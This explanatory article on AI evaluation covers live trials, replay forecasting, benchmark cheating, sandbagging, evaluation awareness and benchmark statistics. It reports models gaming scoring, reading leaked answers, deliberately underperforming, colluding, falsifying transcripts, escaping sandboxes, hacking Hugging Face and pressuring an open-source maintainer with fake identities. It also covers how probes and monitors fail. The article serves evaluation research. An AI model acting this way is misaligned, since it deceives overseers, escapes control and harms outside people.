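Researchers can avoid these problems by comparing two AI models, so that nobody has to work without AI. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, 1.8 times as fast. Everyone did the same task, so nobody could hold back the tasks on which AI would help most. But results from a single task chosen by researchers are weak evidence of how much time the newer model would save in people's ordinary work.

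### Ability, benefit and engagement

A live trial can measure at least three different things, and a new version of a model can improve one while making another worse.

| What the trial measures | Example of an outcome | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's ability | Share of answers that independent checkers find correct | Which questions users happen to ask |
| Benefit to the user | Time taken to finish a task chosen beforehand | The user's skill and the other steps in the work |
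| Engagement | Number of messages or time spent in the app | Habit, enjoyment and the need to ask again |

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, examined whether developers get more done with a model that scores higher on benchmarks. In June 2026, a US export control order made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The study did not assign developers to models at random, but the Fable 5 users did not choose when to switch.

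Access to Fable 5 raised the share of developers' code changes that became part of a project within seven days by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. This is weak evidence that the better model made no difference to their work. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users were already getting about 93% of their changes into projects, so the measure had little room to rise, like a nearly saturated static benchmark. The measure is also a poor indicator of quality, because developers had approved 95% of their own changes in a sample of 2,019. And after Fable 5 returned, the developers used it for only about 27% of their changes, which would dilute any effect.

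Greater ability may also bring little benefit because another step in the work is slow. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The firms' developers produced 30% more code, but the amount of completed software didn't rise significantly, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The average time to review a change rose from about 7 days to 10.5. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that some randomised trials found no significant effect on the number of accepted code changes, while others found a significant rise.

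Asking people how much AI helps them isn't a safe substitute for measuring it. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged AI's effect on their work.

Engagement is easier to measure than benefit, since the company's computers already record every message. But it can rise because the product has got worse. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet formula:

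| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| People who get a working formula | 900, after one message each | 700, after three messages each |
| People who give up | 100, after two messages each | 300, after five messages each |
| Total messages | 1,100 | 3,600 |

Version B gets more than three times as many messages but helps 200 fewer people. An A/B test would correctly find that version B increases engagement, and a company that wanted more engagement would release it. Random assignment can't correct for a badly chosen outcome. Counting return visits would help here, because people who gave up might not come back. But people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

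A company can reduce this risk by making task success the main outcome and setting limits on errors and cost, as GitHub did for its scanner. It could then record engagement without using it to decide which version to release.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer can also use real conversations to test a model before anyone outside the company uses it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that mainly measures how often a model misbehaves:

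1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and cuts each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply, which the user never sees.
3. Another model checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool, and an automated audit looks for new ones.
4. OpenAI uses the rate of each kind as a forecast of how often it will occur after release.
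5. After the release, OpenAI measures the same rates in real conversations and compares them with the forecasts.

The prompts come from ordinary use, so the model is also much less likely to detect that it is being tested. But the method is only partly live, because the user can't respond to the new reply.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, the forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

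Among the kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in seven, about as often as guessing would be. This fits Bowman's warning that a collection of a model's failures doesn't show how often it fails in ordinary use.

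A forecast that rates would stay the same as the previous model's was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations gave a better estimate than this forecast for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and was no better on average. It did better for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially, but a developer can't know in advance which rates will change that much.

The largest forecasting error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a calculation but presents this as a search for information. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the test software and the real ChatGPT, so better engineering might reduce it. Their audit found calculator hacking when they replayed conversations with the earlier GPT-5.1. The behavior was new in that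 model and would have been visible before its release.

This method is likely to miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, so developers still need people who deliberately try to make the model fail.

### Consent, privacy and exposure to faults

The developers in METR's trials and the 800 chatbot users knew they were taking part in a study, and the researchers paid them. People in a company's A/B test often don't know they are in one, and may have agreed only to general terms of use when they signed up.

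People in a trial may also receive a faulty product. Suppose a company wants to detect a rise from 1% to 1.2% in the share of users who receive a harmful answer. By the rule of thumb, it needs about 40,000 users in each group. At the higher rate, nearly 500 people with the new version would receive a harmful answer during the test. A company can start with a small group and stop if something goes badly wrong, but a small group reveals only large or common problems.

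Replaying conversations avoids exposing users to the new model's answers, but a model that can act might still delete files or leak information during the test. To prevent this, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses when it tested coding agents on about 120,000 records of its employees' work. When the imitating model had enough information about the original work, a model asked to tell the real record from the simulated one did no better than chance.

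The conversations are private. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and automatically removed identifying information. It also left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. These exclusions make the forecasts less representative. For example, the forecasts may not apply to a company that uses the model to read its contracts.

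Outside researchers can't normally obtain such conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 published with users' consent. According to Williams and colleagues, forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts were much less accurate for misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks, which rarely appear in the older conversations.

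## What happens when the model itself cheats or holds back?

A model can cheat by passing a test without doing the task, or sandbag by deliberately failing a task it can do. Both undermine the way evaluators usually read results, which is to take a correct answer as evidence that the model can do the task and a wrong one as evidence that it can't. Either can be easier if the model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

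Cheating has become a bigger concern now that many benchmarks test agents, which use tools to run programs, search the web and work through long tasks. NIST warns that agents can use the same tools to cheat.

### Attacking the benchmark

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley showed that an agent could get high benchmark scores by cheating, without solving a single task. They built the agent to look for flaws in benchmarks and ran it on eight well-known agent benchmarks. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that it scored 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests the use of a desktop computer.

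AI Beat (2026) points out that most of the flaws were simple. daily.dev lists seven recurring kinds. In some cases, nothing separated the agent from the scoring program, so the agent could interfere with it. In others, the answers came with the test. One benchmark's scoring program didn't check the content of answers, so an empty reply earned full marks.

These results show that the flaws can be exploited, but not how often ordinary models exploit them. A model with a high score on one of the eight benchmarks may have solved the tasks as intended, but someone has to check how it got that score.

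The audit was an adversarial evaluation of the benchmark itself, and a benchmark's makers can run one before publishing it. They can first test an agent that does nothing, which should score no better than guessing. Then they can instruct an agent to raise its score by any means except solving the tasks, fix the flaws it finds, and repeat the test. They also have to confirm that correct solutions still pass, because strict scoring can reject them, as it did in SWE-bench Verified.

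A failed attack doesn't prove that a benchmark is sound. The Go program KataGo, for example, learnt to beat every earlier attacker but still lost to new ones.

### How often models cheat

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models cheat without encouragement. Researchers at the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions. To solve a puzzle, a model has to find a hidden string called a flag. The models could search the web, where people had published solutions.

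Each model attempted every task under three conditions:

- no instruction about cheating
- a standard instruction to solve the task legitimately, without looking up the solution or reading the flag from the test's own files
- a severe instruction, which listed forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure

This produced 1,518 runs. A language model read each run's transcript, the full record of what the tested model wrote and did. Because the language model tended to miss brief signs of cheating in long transcripts, a second program searched for suspicious patterns. The language model then reconsidered the cases where the two disagreed, and a person settled any that remained unresolved.

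Without an instruction, the models passed 210 of 506 attempts, or 41.5%. They cheated in 78 of those passes (37.1%), which leaves 132 honest passes, or 26.1% of all attempts. They also cheated in 89 failed attempts. Only one model never cheated in this condition, and it passed none of the tasks.

| Model | Passes with no instruction | Honest passes with no instruction | Honest passes with standard instruction | Honest passes with severe instruction |
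|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap between 41.5% and 26.1% to cheating, and describe GPT-5.4's score as inflated fivefold. But a model that cheats on a task may also be able to solve it honestly. Claude Opus 4.8 originally had 19 passes, only eight of them honest. With the standard instruction it had 20 honest passes, so the original 19 didn't overstate what it could do.

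Across models, the honest pass rate rose to 36.0% with the standard instruction (excluding one model whose run failed) and 34.4% with the severe one. The original 41.5% was therefore probably about six or seven points too high as a measure of ability, and the honest rate of 26.1% was eight to ten points too low. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, and the researchers estimate that chance alone could change a model's result by about four tasks.

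It is also debatable whether all of this was cheating. In the first condition, the researchers supplied a search tool and set no rule against looking up solutions, and 96% of the cheating involved web search. Earlier audits of Cybench found cheating in only 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs, but they covered fewer kinds of behaviour, and some may have included tests whose instructions already prohibited cheating.

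Instructions greatly reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. The share of passes that involved cheating fell from 37.1% to 14.7% with the standard instruction and to 5.9% with the severe one. Attempts to cheat through web search fell from 161 to 25, but attempts to get the answer from the test's own files and systems rose from 15 to 20, and seven models began trying this. In seven runs with the severe instruction, the model mentioned the rule and then broke it.

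A more direct way to measure cheating is to set tasks that nobody can solve honestly. ImpossibleBench does this with programming tasks, so any pass must come from a shortcut. Kouremetis and colleagues report that stricter instructions cut the cheating rate on these tasks from over 85% to as low as 1%.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found that every model it examined tried to cheat. Its cybersecurity tasks have explicit rules, so there is less doubt about what counts as cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating at 14.1%. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* concludes that how developers train a model has a large influence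 on cheating.

Asking the models whether they had cheated was unreliable, because they didn't consistently admit it. They described cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI staff therefore read transcripts before publishing a capability result, and they know of no successful cheating in the results they have reported. This takes time and doesn't always make a result reliable. AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

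### Recognising the test

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In early 2026, Anthropic investigated how Claude Opus 4.6 had answered them. When several copies of the model worked together, 11 answers came from leaked benchmark material, according to pkm-wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*. Most of the leaks were ordinary, such as research papers and blog posts that quoted the questions.

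In two BrowseComp runs, Claude Opus 4.6 began to suspect that its question came from a test. It worked out which test without being told the name, then found the encrypted answers and decoded them. The Decoder reports that the model first ruled out GAIA by checking 122 of that benchmark's questions. One of the two runs used 40.5 million tokens, 38 times the median, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026).

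The model recognised the test and used this to get the answer on about 0.16% of the questions. When Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran all 11 questions, the model still got eight right, and its score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also reran 11 questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which still got five right, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

These figures cover only the cases where a model recognised the test, acted on it and left evidence. A model could also recognise a test without mentioning it. That matters most when evaluators want to know how a model will behave, because it could follow the rules only while it thinks someone is checking. After testing whether recent models would undermine safety research, AISI said it couldn't rule out that they had behaved differently because they recognised the tests.

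One response is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up that models couldn't reliably tell apart from real use. OpenAI's replays of real ChatGPT conversations have the same advantage.

### Why harder questions don't reveal hidden ability

Suppose model A can solve 40% of a set of tasks, while model B can solve 90% but deliberately solves only 40%, so their scores are the same. If the tester switches to harder tasks, A might fall to 20%, and B can aim for 20% as well. A tester who built a test from B's failures would mistake its deliberate errors for real weaknesses. Using questions B has never seen doesn't help either, because B can deliberately fail those too.

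If a model passes a sound test without cheating or remembering the answers, it has at least the ability the test measures. Failing doesn't put an upper limit on what it can do. This is a serious problem for tests of dangerous capabilities, because developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect models that deliberately underperform. Researchers from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. The red team prepared five models and trained two of them to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers could measure a model's hidden ability by supplying the password. The other three models were not trained to underperform, but the red team could give any model odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the other team.

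The blue team had to identify the sandbaggers. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal calculations for signs of deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the odd habits also set them off.

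Sandbagging models were especially hard to detect when the red team had trained them to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model. An evaluator can't expect to catch these imitators by looking for wrong answers to easy questions alongside correct answers to difficult ones.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same result as calling every model a sandbagger.

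The training was much better at recovering hidden ability than at identifying which models had hidden it. A single correct demonstration of a task from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. One example can teach a model very little, so a large improvement suggests that the ability was already there. But the scores of honest models sometimes rose too, perhaps because the example showed them what an answer should look like. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know whether it was sandbagging.

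Training a model on a correct demonstration worked only if the demonstration came from the test on which the model was sandbagging. Training the models to stop refusing requests didn't work. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on correct demonstrations to remove possible sandbagging. Outside evaluators can do this only if the developer lets them train the model, and they need at least one correct solution, which may not exist for the most difficult tasks.

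The result may also be too optimistic. The red team used a password to build in the sandbagging, but a model that hides its ability in pursuit of some goal might resist the training. The study had only ten models, including those from a practice game, and one blue team, which is too few for a reliable detection rate. It also doesn't show how often models sandbag without being trained to.

### Two incidents in July 2026

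In cybersecurity tests, evaluators often remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do at its best. In July 2026, agents in two such tests took harmful action against people and organisations outside the tests.

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models attack weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. But the agents all installed software from a shared internal store, and some found they could use the store to leave messages for each other.

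Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, because the weakness the agent had to use couldn't be exploited. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that agents given these tasks began looking for a way to pass anyway. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within four hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task (Greenblatt, 2026).

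The agents expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive or alter the program. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not included that check, and the flags would have passed. Some agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the software store. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and 13, they gained control of parts of the company's systems and copied private data and code. METR found that their main aim was to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers.

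In its technical report, OpenAI describes several earlier warnings. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised against stopping the run because they saw no need. On July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI connected its agents with the attack.

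A score from these runs would have measured ability poorly, because an agent could have passed a task it hadn't solved and would have received no credit for the skill it showed in breaking into real systems.

The incident also showed that transcripts can be wrong. Agents found a way to run one command while the record showed another, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained such false entries. All the false entries METR saw were small tests that a reader could easily spot. To examine about 1,300 very long transcripts, METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. It also looked mostly at July 7 to 13, so its findings don't cover the messages in May or the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

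#### AISI's test with internet access

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on simulated computer networks, with the developers' filters against misuse switched off. It gave the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that went beyond the test, across ten of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

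In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the tests within an hour.

As at OpenAI, mistakes in the test contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. But agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain it. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were no longer independent.

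The case also shows that a model can wrongly treat real people as part of a test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent reasoned that the website was probably real, but apparently concluded that the developers on it were part of the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They therefore advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

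Anthropic found four incidents of its own in cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. To look for more cases, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an initial scan, and found no others as serious.

Cutting off the internet completely would prevent many of these problems, but it could also make a model look less capable than it would be in an attacker's hands. AISI is instead building controls that limit what an agent can reach and monitoring that can block an action during a test. It is also adding checks that each task is described correctly and can be solved as intended. Some of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, while AISI's task had a permitted solution but a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that none existed.

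### Which methods address which behaviour

No method in the table reliably reveals sandbagging. Training on a correct demonstration has worked best so far.

| Method | Cheating | Evaluation awareness | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial tests | Attacking the benchmark before release exposes flaws in its scoring. Harder questions don't prevent cheating | Little help, and contrived questions may make the test more obvious | No help, because a model can also fail harder questions on purpose |
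| Live tests | New tasks have no published solutions to copy, but an agent may still interfere with the scoring | Requests from real users are harder to distinguish from ordinary use | No help, because a model can also fail new questions on purpose |
| Isolation | Keeps answers, the web and the scoring program out of reach, as long as it has no gaps | Stops a model from looking up the answers, but not from recognising the test | No help |
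| Reading transcripts | Catches many cases, but a model may not explain its actions and may falsify the record | Reveals it only when the model mentions it or acts on it | Unreliable, especially if the model imitates a weaker one |

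## When is a static benchmark still the better choice?

A static benchmark is the better choice when a decision needs an answer the same day. A developer who has just changed a model's training can use a fixed set of questions to check within hours whether its arithmetic has got worse. A forecasting test would take weeks, and with new adversarial questions the developer couldn't tell whether the model had changed or the questions had become harder. Anyone who doubts a static result can rerun the same questions, and researchers can use them years later to compare a new model with an old one.

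Reusing questions also saves money, because the test's makers pay to write and check them only once. Running them can still be expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (2024) reports that some large collections of benchmarks take thousands of GPU hours per model.

The difficulty of a fixed test's questions determines how many years of progress it can cover. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test separates models well only around that level, as *A benchmark is a sensor* explains. A mix of easy and hard questions covers a wider range, but fewer of them are close to any one model's level, so the results are noisier unless the test is large.

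### Why rankings can outlast scores

A static benchmark can be enough for a researcher choosing between two designs, who needs to know only which one ranks higher. Under statistical theory, researchers should keep test data locked away, but they published it and tuned their models against it for years. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes how this can lead to overfitting. But in an essay with the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks still drove real progress, because the ranking of models usually carried over to new data even when their scores didn't.

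The best-known evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, followed the original procedure to collect 10,000 new photographs. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on them, but their ranking barely changed. The model that scored highest on the old photographs, at 82.9%, came third on the new ones, at 72.2%, just behind the new leader.

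If years of tuning to the test had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most. They lost slightly less. The results closely followed the line

new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2,

so a model with 80% on the old photographs would get about 68.6% on the new ones, and a model with 70% would get 57.5%. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were a little harder. They had matched them to the old ones by how often people agreed with the label, and *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) found that a statistical bias in this matching explained most of the drop. Correcting for it reduced the drop from 11.7 points to 3.6.

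### Do the rankings of language models hold up?

Hardt expects rankings to be less reliable for language models. Each model is trained on its own mixture of web text, so a worse model may rank higher because its training prepared it better for the test. Many leaderboards also combine results from several tasks, and adding weak models to these can change the order at the top, as adding models can on Arena. Hardt considers today's benchmarks fundamentally broken but not beyond repair, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

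New questions of the same kind haven't changed how models rank much so far. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared 47 public models' results on four benchmarks, including GSM8K and HellaSwag, with their results on reworded versions of the same questions. No model moved more than three places in the overall ranking. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.997. With newly written questions, it was 0.972.

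Xiao and Cheng also included models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions. One of these fell 17 places on GSM8K when the wording changed, while a model trained only on the benchmark's legitimate practice data didn't fall. The method can therefore detect memorisation. Memorisation changes a ranking only when some models have memorised more than others. In a simulation, the ranking changed noticeably only once half the models were given an unfair advantage of about 16 percentage points on half the questions.

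This is good evidence that memorisation hadn't substantially changed the overall ranking, but weaker evidence about which model comes first. If 46 of the 47 models had each swapped places with a neighbour, the Spearman rank correlation would still be 0.997. The models also date from around 2023 and 2024, and some were much more capable than others, which makes a stable order easier to achieve. Neighbouring models are harder to rank. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) found, on every benchmark it examined, questions that consistently favoured one family of models, so a narrow lead can depend on which questions the test includes.

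Other experiments gave mixed results on whether rewording changes model rankings. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found lower scores but largely the same rankings. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), rankings were stable on MMLU but less so on the reading test SQuAD and on AMEGA, a medical benchmark. *Position* (2025) also found that rewording could distort rankings, though it tested only seven small models.

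Model rankings often differ from one benchmark to another. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared the rankings of 61 models on 24 benchmarks. On average, two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order. This corresponds to a Kendall's τ of 0.52, which is the share of pairs ordered the same way minus the share ordered oppositely. When the researchers first trained every model on the same material for each benchmark, average agreement rose to about 88% of pairs (τ = 0.76), which suggests that unequal preparation had caused much of the disagreement.

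Equal practice suits a company that already plans to train a model for its own work. It is less useful for choosing a finished product, because it measures how good a model could become with more training. Outside testers also often can't train the leading commercial models.

### Fixed questions don't fix the score

A test is repeatable only if the tester also repeats its settings, such as the instructions the model receives and the amount of randomness in its answers. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss averaged from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond under different settings. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so these differences weren't statistically significant, and repeated runs with the same settings varied by about as much. Two published scores a few points apart may therefore come from equally good models.

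The differences are larger for agents. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the software that operates the agent moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. With weak software, a model can score far below what it is capable of.

The company that hosts the model also affects the score. Some hosts cut answers short, and one ignored the setting that controls how long gpt-oss reasons, so all three reasoning levels gave the same result. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer-service test, between two ways of connecting to its own model.

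*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* observes that most people compare a new headline number with the previous one, although the two often come from very different test conditions. Epoch AI suggests running all models with the same standard agent software to compare them fairly. To find out the most that AI can do, it suggests using leading products such as Claude Code, though this makes results harder to reproduce. Either way, if testers publish their settings and rerun old models after a change, readers can separate progress in the models from progress in the software.

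### Keeping the questions secret

A held-out set is a group of test questions that the organisers keep private so that nobody can train on them. If they split the questions at random into a public and a private half, a model that does much better on the public half was probably trained on it or tuned to it. But with 200 questions in each half and scores around 80%, chance can produce a gap of about eight points, so a small private set reveals only serious leaks.

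When a benchmark's questions are private, outsiders can't check them for errors or bias, and have to trust the owner not to give one developer early access. The owner also has to trust developers, because testing a model that runs on its developer's servers means sending every question there.

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, propose a system called PeerBench to reduce this reliance on a single owner. They compare it to a supervised exam with secret questions, which would run alongside open benchmarks. Ideally, every model would run in the same sealed environment. Their prototype works like this:

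1. A contributor writes a test and a scoring program, and registers a digital fingerprint of both. Any later change would produce a different fingerprint.
2. All registered models take the test immediately, and each takes it only once.
3. At least three reviewers see small random parts of the test and rate its quality from −1 to 2.
4. The test joins a limited pool of live tests. To make room, the system retires a worthless test or, if there is none, the oldest.
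5. The system publishes the retired test with the models' answers and the reviews, and never uses it for scoring again.

Better tests count for more in a model's average score. A test's weight is

*w* = max(0, 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, reputation / 100)).

A test with a quality of 1.5 from a contributor with a reputation of 100 gets a weight of 1.35. If the average rating is −1, the weight is zero even for the most reputable contributor. In the full design, contributors and reviewers also deposit money, which they lose if they cheat.

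These rules don't remove the need for trust. The fingerprint proves that the contributor didn't change the test, but not that they kept it secret. Publishing the test later lets outsiders find errors, but only after the scores have influenced people. Reviewers gain reputation by agreeing with the consensus, so one who correctly spots an error that everyone else missed may lose some. The prototype isn't sealed, because the developers run the models themselves and could record the questions for their next model.

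If a contributor writes a test after a model comes out, the questions can favour or disadvantage that model. Wohnig and colleagues think the fairest method is to write the questions before any of the models come out and test all the models at once. Developers would then have to wait for the next test date, and models from different dates would answer different questions.

### Comparing scores when the questions change

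Testers can link two versions of a test by giving both to the same reference model. Suppose the reference model scores 50% on version 1 and 40% on version 2, so version 2 is harder. If model A scores 60% on version 1 and model B scores 55% on version 2, B may be the better model despite its lower score, because it took the harder version.

Subtracting percentages works badly near the ends of the scale. A model can lead by 15 points when the reference scores 40%, but by at most 10 when the reference scores 90%. Testers therefore usually convert a score *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which have no upper or lower limit.

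| | Reference model | Model tested | Lead over reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (model A) | 50%, log-odds 0 | 60%, log-odds 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Version 2 (model B) | 40%, log-odds −0.41 | 55%, log-odds 0.20 | 0.61 |

B leads the reference model by more than A does, and its lead corresponds to a score of about 65% on version 1, compared with A's 60%. This assumes that both versions test the same ability and that the reference model has no special advantage on either. The reference model and its settings also have to stay the same, which is difficult if a company withdraws or updates the model.

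The estimate is less certain than any of the four scores because it combines the sampling error in all of them. With 200 questions in each version, the standard error of the difference between A and B is about 0.29, larger than B's lead of 0.20. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take roughly 1,600 questions per version.

#### Item response theory

Exam boards have long had to compare students who took different papers. They use item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model,

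P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − *b*))),

where θ is ability and *b* is difficulty. It is the Bradley–Terry formula with a question as the opponent. Two AI models don't need to take the same test, provided that shared questions or other models connect their results.

The method assumes that two models of equal ability have the same chance of answering any given question correctly. Memorised questions and questions that favour one family of models break this assumption. Testers who keep some old questions as anchors in each new version therefore have to watch for leaks. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) tested how stable such a scale was by leaving out one model at a time. The estimated abilities shifted by at most 0.082, which is about two percentage points for a model scoring 50%. The scale might still not suit a very different group of models.

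#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the same idea to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI now uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. A retired benchmark is still useful here, because it connects recent models to older ones that never took the newer tests. The formula is

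expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallower slope.

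Epoch AI first adjusts the scores for guessing, so that 62.5% on a test with four options per question becomes 50%. It also adjusts for known errors in the answer key. If a model has several scores on a benchmark, Epoch AI uses the highest. This helps show what the model can do at its best, but a model tested many times has more chances of a lucky result.

The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ, where equal differences in points needn't mean equal differences in ability. A rise from 130 to 140 may therefore be a smaller improvement than one from 140 to 150.

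A single number also can't show that a model is good at some things and bad at others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Faults in the benchmarks also affect the index, which still includes SWE-bench Verified even though OpenAI has abandoned it.

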